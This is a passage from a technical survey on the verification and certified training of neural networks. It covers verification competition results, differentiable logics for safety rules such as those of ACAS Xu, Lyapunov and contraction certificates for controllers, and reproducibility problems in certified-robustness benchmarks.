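In the two-input network at radius 0.3, z = x₁ + x₂ ranges over [0.9, 2.1], so this formula replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original but harder to verify. Verification time therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute.

### The verification competitions

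VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark can total up to six hours. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100 points and the others a proportional score, so benchmarks count equally regardless of how many problems they contain.

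The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in the regular track, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 in the extended track. The networks ranged from small fully connected controllers to residual networks, vision transformers and a 138-million-parameter image classifier. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, with 1,228.4. The three ranked in the same order when the organisers accepted counterexamples with tiny rounding differences. Under that rule, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 1,600 points. It solved 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

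In July 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points and solved 94% of the regular problems. Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. NeuralSAT fell to fourth with 1,725.5, after penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples reduced its score on two benchmarks to zero.

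The next table breaks down α,β-CROWN's 2026 results by type of network, using the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
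| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CNN7 with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Several benchmarks deliberately leave out easy problems, so these figures are not accuracies. Verifiers have improved a lot. For the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

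The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Many problems remained unsolved for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while none did for VGG16, which has 138 million. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably keeps most neurons stable. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, a false proof could easily go unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had already removed cases where a strong attack succeeded.

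SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows what branching contributes. It runs PGD and tries CROWN bounds with and without optimised slopes, but never branches. On the malware classifiers it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On the collision-avoidance networks it proved 54 of 139. On the CNN7 networks it found all 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties.

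Those CNN7 networks come from MTL-IBP, so their training already included interval bounds. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six of these networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6.6% of images timed out with the standard CNN7 and 14.3% with a wider version. The wider network's timeouts alone took more than 16 days of computing. At 8/255, 1.3% timed out with each network. One likely reason is that training at the larger radius relies more on interval bounds, which leaves less work for branch and bound.

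## Can properties other than local robustness be trained in and proved?

A verifier can check any property written as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs, even one that doesn't involve class labels. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 small networks. Each network takes in the distance ρ to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

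One of the system's ten safety rules covers an intruder that is far away and much slower. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst advisory. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, state the rule with distances in feet and speeds in feet per second. As a single formula it reads

$$\forall x:\;\big(\rho\ge 55947.691\,\wedge\,v_{\text{own}}\ge 1145\,\wedge\,v_{\text{int}}\le 60\big)\Rightarrow\big(y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WL}}\,\vee\,y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{WR}}\,\vee\,y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SL}}\,\vee\,y_{\text{COC}}<y_{\text{SR}}\big),$$

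where ∀ means "for every", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ⇒ "implies".

The left-hand side describes a large box of inputs instead of a small ball around one example, so a proof also covers situations that aren't in any dataset. The right-hand side rules out one bad ranking and allows all others.

### Turning a formula into a penalty

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a formula into a number that gradient descent can lower. One of the first designed for neural networks was DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019. In DL2, zero means true and larger numbers mean further from true. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its main rules:

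- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either one is zero.
- "Not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not a ≤ b" becomes "b < a".
- "A implies B" becomes "(not A) or B".

A strict inequality also adds a constant penalty when the two sides are equal, which the following example leaves out.

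For the collision-avoidance rule, training can take its inputs from the box on the left-hand side, so only the right-hand side needs translating. Suppose that at some input in the box the scores are 3 for COC, 1 for WL, 2.5 for WR, and 2 for SL and SR. COC has the highest score, which breaks the rule. Comparing COC's score with each of the other four gives penalties of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1, and their product is 1.

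Fuzzy logics start from truth values between 0 and 1. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller truth value and "or" the larger. The matching choice for penalties is to take the smallest one for "or". A third option is a smooth version of the minimum,

$$-\tfrac1p\log\big(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\big),$$

which approaches the true minimum as p grows. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use it in a logic they call QLL. The table shows how fast each version of the penalty changes with each score in the example. Gradient descent lowers the scores with positive entries and raises those with negative ones.

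| Version of "or" | Penalty | COC | WL | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (DL2) | 1.00 | 4.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth minimum, p = 5 | 0.47 | 1.00 | −0.0005 | −0.86 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The minimum changes only the scores of COC and the advisory closest to overtaking it, while the other two versions change every score. The product flattens near the boundary. If COC exceeds each of the other scores by only 0.1, the rule is still broken, but the DL2 penalty is 0.0001 and its slope with respect to COC is 0.004, compared with 1 for the minimum.

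"And" and "implies" cause similar trouble in fuzzy logics. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "a and b" becomes max(0, a + b − 1). For truth values of 0.5 and 0.2, both the result and its gradient are 0, so training gets no signal even though neither statement is fully true. In Gödel logic, an implication is fully true when its premise is less true than its conclusion, and otherwise takes the truth value of the conclusion. In the second case, gradient descent can only raise the truth value of the conclusion.

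No translation has every desirable property. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that an operation for "and" cannot satisfy all three of these conditions:

- "A and A" has the same value as A.
- The grouping of three or more statements makes no difference.
- Making either statement truer always makes the whole truer.

The minimum fails the last condition. QLL drops the first instead, so repeating a statement changes its value by (log 2)/p. Because the penalty is smooth, it can also indicate that a rule is satisfied when it is broken. QLL counts values of zero or less as true, and with p = 1 the scores in the example give −0.39 even though they break the rule. This threshold is exact only in the limit of infinite p.

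### What a low penalty proves

Property-driven training adds the penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in B}\,[\![\varphi]\!](x').$$

Here B is the region the rule covers, φ is the condition on the outputs, and ⟦φ⟧ is its penalty. This is adversarial training with a different inner loss, and PGD again approximates the maximum.

Flinkow and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a controller for a gliding drone, which steers by moving its centre of mass. One rule requires the network to pitch the drone down whenever it is far above its intended path. Under attack, the rule held at 34.4% of test points after ordinary training and at 98.4% after training with DL2. Another rule limits how fast the output can change with the input. It held at none of the points after ordinary training, at 71.9% with DL2 and at 93.8% with a fuzzy logic. Training with the rules made the controller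 less accurate, and for the second rule its error was five to six times as large as after ordinary training. The percentages come from attacks, so they are upper estimates of how often the rules hold.

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues shows how far off such estimates can be. They trained MNIST classifiers to rank the correct class highest throughout an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2. They then attacked each network and ran the Marabou verifier on a random subset of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table gives averages over five runs. STL stands for Signal Temporal Logic, a logic for rules about signals over time. The study used a version that Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted to gradient-based training.

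| Logic used in training | Clean accuracy | Held under attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Product (fuzzy) | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The network trained with product logic looks the most robust under attack but is among the worst under verification. Marabou found real counterexamples for about 99.5% of the images it checked and left only 0.5% undecided, so loose bounds can't explain the difference. The attack found counterexamples for 5.7%. This is a severe case of gradient masking. A likely cause is that fuzzy penalties have no gradient once a rule holds, so PGD has no gradient to guide it towards a nearby violation. QLL's penalty still has a gradient when the rule holds.

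QLL also did best on a rule that clothing should never be mistaken for footwear. The verifier proved this rule for 87.2% of images with QLL and 31.0% with DL2, though the rule held under attack for at least 99% of images with both. The networks were small, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for QLL's 46.0%. For robustness itself, Gowal and colleagues' interval training did far better on MNIST even at radius 0.3, though with a different network.

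Which logic is best in general remains unclear. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) proposed a common language for defining and comparing these logics in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, but *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still describes the choice as unclear.

### Splitting the input region during training

A sound bound over the whole region can replace the sampled points. But a region defined by a rule like the one for ACAS Xu is much larger than a perturbation ball, so the bounds are looser. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by splitting the region during training.

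Their small example is a warning system for a car. The network receives the speed v at which an object approaches and its direction θ, and computes two scores:

$$y_{\text{report}}=q_1-q_2,\qquad y_{\text{ignore}}=0.5q_1+q_2,$$

with q₁ = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = ReLU(v − θ). The rule is that the car must not ignore an object in front of it unless the object is moving away. Formally, the "report" score must be higher whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. The input v = 4, θ = 1 breaks the rule, because "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25.

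Interval bounds over the whole region allow "ignore" to lead by as much as 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. Cutting the region in half along both inputs gives four smaller boxes with bounds between 3.125 and 9.125, which shows that at least part of the original 11.875 was looseness. ART uses this effect in a loop:

1. Compute a bound on the worst violation in every box, and add these bounds to the ordinary loss.
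2. Update the weights by gradient descent.
3. Pick the boxes with the largest bounds. Cut each in half along the input that seems to contribute most to the bound, judged by the bound's slope times the width of the box.
4. Repeat until every bound is zero and the network is accurate enough.

When every bound is zero, the network satisfies the rule throughout the region, so a final loss of zero is a proof. The example took 11 rounds and 76 boxes. Splitting the input space is practical here because an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. Complete verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead.

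Earlier verification had found that 36 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks broke at least one rule. Lin and colleagues retrained these 36 with linear bounds similar to CROWN's, and all became provably safe, taking an average of 69 seconds each. Without splitting, only 94.4% became provably safe, and accuracy was lower. The original training data isn't public, so Lin and colleagues used the original networks to label random inputs. The retrained networks matched these labels on 96.1% of test inputs on average. Some of the disagreement is desirable, because the original labels include unsafe advisories. The nine networks that were already safe give a better estimate of the unwanted changes. After the same training, their outputs matched the original labels on 96.3% of inputs.

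A simpler loop feeds a verifier's counterexamples back to the network as training data. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight representative ACAS Xu networks, training on all the counterexamples from an external verifier together with the ordinary data. In most cases the networks still violated the rules after 20 epochs, when progress had stopped, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Training on 5,000 random points from the regions where the rules apply also failed in most cases. Each counterexample corrects the network at only one point, which doesn't prevent new violations nearby.

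ART doesn't always produce a network that satisfies every rule. On a dataset with 500 rules about whether two vehicles will collide, the original network satisfied 328 rules and the network trained with ART satisfied 481, while accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%. *Trainify* applies a similar loop to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. It trains the network on a finite set of coarse regions of states and uses counterexamples to decide which regions to refine.

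### A navigation network that no tool could verify

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to take a small vision network through the whole process. Their robot car follows a track built from Lego road plates. The network predicts the coordinates of the track's centre from a 112 × 112-pixel greyscale image. It has about 234,000 parameters, and the dataset contained 385 images.

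The specification was a form of local robustness for predicted numbers instead of classes: if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate may change by more than δ. Bukhari and colleagues trained one network on the images alone and another with an added Gödel-logic penalty. The penalty made the rule hold far more often under attack. They then tried to prove the rule with several verifiers:

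- α,β-CROWN could not handle a network that predicts numbers without modification.
- Reluplex and a branch-and-bound tool called BaB rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations. Bukhari and colleagues blame its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch of the image, and its final tanh function.
- nnenum stopped with an unspecified error.
- ERAN ran for five seconds and returned "unknown".
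- NNV returned bounds, but they were too wide to be useful.

With pixel changes of 0.001, NNV placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with logic. At 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image for both. So NNV proved neither network robust, despite the paper's title. The training had not rewarded tight bounds. The team had shrunk the images to make verification easier, but had chosen some of the layers without considering what verifiers support.

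They had chosen Gödel logic partly because earlier experiments suggested that the choice of logic matters little. The 2026 MNIST results support this only among the fuzzy logics, where the share of images proved was 0.0% for every logic.

### Rules about behaviour over time

A controller's outputs affect what it receives as input next, so the important properties usually concern a whole sequence of actions. Let x be the state of the system, with the target state at 0, and let F(x) be the state one step later, after the network has acted. A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The Lyapunov condition is that this energy falls at every step,

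$$V(F(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for every } x\neq 0 \text{ in the region}.$$

If the region contains all states with V(x) ≤ c, a system that starts among those states can never leave them, because V never rises. If V and F are continuous and the set is bounded and closed, the system also converges to the target.

Take a system with a single number as its state and F(x) = 1.2x + u, so that without control it drifts away from 0. The controller is a network with two neurons,

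$$u=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x-1).$$

This equals −0.5x for states between −2 and 2 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range, like a motor at full power. With V(x) = x², the condition requires the state to move closer to 0. Between −2 and 2 the next state is 0.7x, so the condition holds. Above 2 the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only when x is below 5. So the controller brings the system to 0 from any state between −5 and 5, but at 5 it can only hold the system in place.

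Interval bounds are too loose to prove this on the range from 1 to 3 in one step. The action lies between −1 and −0.5, so the bounds allow a next state as high as 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1, while the current state could be as low as 1. Splitting the range into ten pieces solves this. For states between 1 and 1.2, for example, the next state is at most 1.44 − 0.5 = 0.94. The pieces must get ever smaller closer to 0, so a proof needs a separate argument for a small area around the target.

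Certified training with branch and bound uses the same kind of splitting to find a controller that satisfies the condition:

1. Cover the region with boxes and compute an upper bound on V(F(x)) − V(x) in each.
2. Add the positive bounds to the loss, and let gradient descent adjust the controller and V together. V can also be a neural network.
3. Split the boxes whose bounds stay positive, and continue training.
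4. Run a verifier over the finished region, and find the largest c for which all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside it.

The bounds also penalise boxes where the condition may hold but the proof fails. Hard boxes keep getting smaller, which tightens their bounds, so training doesn't have to restrict the weights as much.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at one target. Contraction is stronger and requires any two paths to move closer together. A drone with this property can follow a moving reference path because its distance from that path keeps shrinking.

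In the one-dimensional example, any two states between −2 and 2 move 30% closer together at each step. States 3 and 4 move to 2.6 and 3.8, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.2, even though both converge to 0. Contraction in ordinary distance therefore holds on a smaller region than the Lyapunov condition does. A different metric, or way of measuring distance, can enlarge the region by giving more weight to differences far from the target.

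Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, train the controller and the metric together, both as neural networks. The contraction condition is a matrix inequality that has to hold at every state in a box. They use bound propagation to enclose all the matrices that can occur in the box, then check only the 2ⁿ corners of the enclosure. If the inequality holds at every corner, the whole box is a contraction region. On a quadrotor drone model with ten state variables, they obtained a controller, a metric and a verified ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes of training. However, the number of corners grows exponentially with n.

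### Set-based reinforcement learning and the controller benchmarks

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues extend set-based training to reinforcement learning by penalising the size of the set of possible actions. A smaller set leaves less uncertainty about the next state for a verifier to track. They report that, in the best case, their controllers remain verifiable for input perturbations nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning, which does not train for robustness.

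ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying control systems, includes a test of this idea. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and the results of four tools. Each tool computes, step by step, a set containing every state the system could be in, and checks that the set avoids unsafe states or reaches the goal. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The benchmark has two controllers, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The table shows how long each tool took to prove the property.

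| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 32.6 s |

CORA's 180-fold speed-up is the largest, and its developers also helped to develop set-based training. The other tools also did better on the set-trained controller, though the gains were much smaller where a comparison is possible. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so we can't tell from it how typical the gain is.

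Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, simulates an encounter between two aircraft in which nine networks, from the same family as ACAS Xu, advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps. The original specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response. Because some tools can't handle this choice efficiently, the organisers allow them to assume either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest at each step. With the middle acceleration, Sasaki and colleagues report proofs for two of the four initial climb rates and violations for the other two. With the worst acceleration, only one climb rate is safe. A proof for the middle acceleration doesn't cover a pilot who reacts differently, and even choosing the worst acceleration at each step may not produce the worst sequence.

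None of the four tools has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The controller seems safe in simulations, but CORA's computed set of possible states grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach can prove the property only when the range of starting speeds is halved.

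## How robust are certified networks, and can published results be compared?

Researchers have tested certified training most often on image classifiers with ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives the strongest results from two studies that trained networks with many methods under uniform conditions. Kaulen and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) used MN-BaB. Both verifiers rely on branch and bound. Every network is a CNN7. The second column shows the clean accuracy of a CNN7 after ordinary training.

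| Dataset and radius | Clean, ordinary training | Method | Clean | Certified | Verifier and limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | MN-BaB, 1,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
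| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | MN-BaB, 1,000 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | MN-BaB, 1,000 s |

The distillation methods from 2026 reach similar levels. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT certifies slightly more CIFAR-10 images than any network in the table, but it certifies 28.2% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 30.7% for MTL-IBP. De Palma's CC-Dist has slightly higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR on Tiny ImageNet.

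The loss in clean accuracy depends strongly on the radius. Compared with ordinary training, the SABR networks in the table lose about 9 points at 2/255 and 35 points at 8/255. Only part of this loss comes from making the network robust. When Mao and colleagues trained the same network adversarially with PGD, its clean accuracy was 88.7% at 2/255 and 78.7% at 8/255. The remaining loss, about 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255, comes from making the robustness provable with current methods. On MNIST the loss is small. At radius 0.1, a network trained with TAPS had 99.2% clean and 98.5% certified accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

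Attacks on the certified networks show that few robust images go uncertified. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network in CTBench had 35.4% certified accuracy and 36.0% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. At 2/255, the range is 64.4% to 67.7%. The CNN7 trained with PGD had 35.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about the same as the certified network. A network trained with EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, had 42.5%, and much larger networks reach about 74%.

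Different training methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all six certified methods in CTBench certified 2,268 at 8/255, and all six failed on another 5,206. If the methods had failed independently, all six would have certified only about 18 images and failed together on about 766.

### What CTBench changed

Researchers used to compare a new method with figures copied from older papers, which often used a different verifier, time limit or training schedule. They also tended to tune their own method more carefully than the old ones. Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods in one software library, using the same network, verifier and time limit for all six, along with the initialisation and regularisers of Shi and colleagues. They then tuned each method's hyperparameters, such as the weight of a loss term or the training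 radius.

CTBench also identifies two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a batch into smaller parts and normalised each part with its own mean and variance, which are less reliable than those of the full batch. Others changed these statistics between the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. CTBench sets the statistics once per batch. It also penalises the absolute values of the weights to reduce the overfitting that was common with the published settings.

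The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP before and after these changes. The published IBP figures come from Shi et al. (2021).

| Dataset and radius | IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned | Lead, published | Lead, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.38% | 98.37% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.90% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
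| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Where the newer method had led by about half a point, its lead shrank by roughly three quarters. It still leads by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, most of the gain came from tuning. The published settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and better settings raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of tuning and of correcting the code can't be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

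They tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. With CROWN-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.6%. Whether the new network is better depends on how much the user values each kind of accuracy.

### Pareto fronts instead of single scores

Kaulen and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing methods over a whole range of trade-offs. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one of them. A method's Pareto front consists of its networks that no other network trained with the same method dominates. To find the front for one method on one benchmark, they proceeded as follows:

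1. Train ten networks with random hyperparameters.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the hyperparameters.
3. Train a network with the hyperparameters that the model expects to improve the front most, then update the model. Repeat until there are 100 networks.
4. Run the whole search three times, for 300 trials in total, and merge the three fronts.
5. Run α,β-CROWN on the networks on the merged front, leaving out near-duplicates.

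The search used fast incomplete verifiers to measure certified accuracy, because running α,β-CROWN on every trial would take too long. At 8/255, the fast verifiers ranked the final networks almost exactly as α,β-CROWN did. At 2/255, the rank correlation between the two for MTL-IBP was only 0.33 over ten networks, so the search may have missed better settings for that method.

The search also found that CTBench had left some methods poorly tuned. The table compares the CTBench networks with networks from the new fronts.

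| Method | Dataset and radius | Clean, CTBench | Clean, new search | Certified, CTBench | Certified, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| SABR | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 30.6% | 40.6% | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% | 39.8% | 27.7% | 30.7% |

MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 falls from 7.3 points of certified accuracy to 3.6, and its lead over SABR on Tiny ImageNet falls from 6.8 to 1.8. The software is unlikely to explain these changes, because when Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings in their own code, they mostly got results close to the published ones. Moving gradually from the clean loss to the verified loss turned out to be important for CROWN-IBP. Later work, including CTBench, had dropped this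 step and trained on the verified loss alone.

On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. The same is true on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the difference is slight, since SABR also produced a network with 80.2% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy. The choice between them therefore depends on which accuracy matters more for the application.

At 8/255, all four methods in the study contribute to the joint front, and the differences are small. Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP and CROWN-IBP as the best choices for high clean accuracy, but the examples in their table don't show this. One SABR network has 56.1% clean and 34.3% certified accuracy, both higher than the 55.1% and 33.8% of the CROWN-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy. Shi and colleagues had already reached 35.0% certified accuracy with IBP in 2021, and even AD-CERT has added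 less than one point since. Clean accuracy has improved more, by about five points at the same level of certified accuracy.

### Verifiers and time limits

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that three verifiers of increasing strength certified at 2/255 for the same four CTBench networks.

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
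|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The ranking of the four training methods reverses when MN-BaB is used instead of IBP bounds. The choice between two complete verifiers matters much less, as MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound tool, gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

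Long time limits make verification much slower. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the networks on the front with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. They describe this as a more than tenfold reduction, but their figures show a six- to sevenfold one. They also state that the shorter limit preserved the fronts, although in their appendix they report only that it recovered most of the networks on them. On Tiny ImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time.

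A short time limit is therefore good enough for choosing hyperparameters. Final certified accuracies still benefit from a long one, because an image that times out counts as uncertified even if the network is robust on that image. Kaulen and colleagues favour designing networks that are quick to verify over raising the limits further.

### Tuning on the test set

Both studies chose hyperparameters using test-set results, as many papers in this field do. This makes results look better than they are, because the best of many trials usually owes part of its score to luck. For example, if ten settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 0.8 points too high on average.

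To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing hyperparameters, and used the test set only for the final evaluation. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified networks generalise.

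Some of the gap may instead arise because setting aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images leaves fewer to learn from, unless one retrains the final networks on all of them. But choosing the best result on the test set inflates accuracy in any case, and this applies to the best accuracies in both studies.

CTBench has a similar problem with seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. Mao and colleagues obtained their main results with one fixed seed, then retrained every method with three. Certified accuracy averaged over the three seeds was below the main result in 23 of 30 cases, by up to 0.7 points. Many earlier papers reported only the best result from three seeds.

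### How much depends on the seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a far larger effect. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% clean accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At radius 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.06 points for clean accuracy.

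Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP, SABR and LipNeXt. The improvements range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of the papers reports confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing.

However, they trained their networks with cross-entropy and no robustness term, whereas the 11 papers cover networks designed or trained to be certifiable. Cross-entropy alone doesn't control how close the nearest adversarial example is or how loose the verifier's bounds are, so both can vary a lot between seeds.

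The choice of radius magnifies this variation. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. So if changing the seed shrinks a network's certified radii by 0.001, its certified accuracy at 0.007 can drop by about 30 points. Certified training on MNIST usually targets radii of 0.1 or 0.3, which are at least 14 times larger than 0.007.

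The next table sets this result beside the seed variation that Mao and colleagues measured for certified methods.

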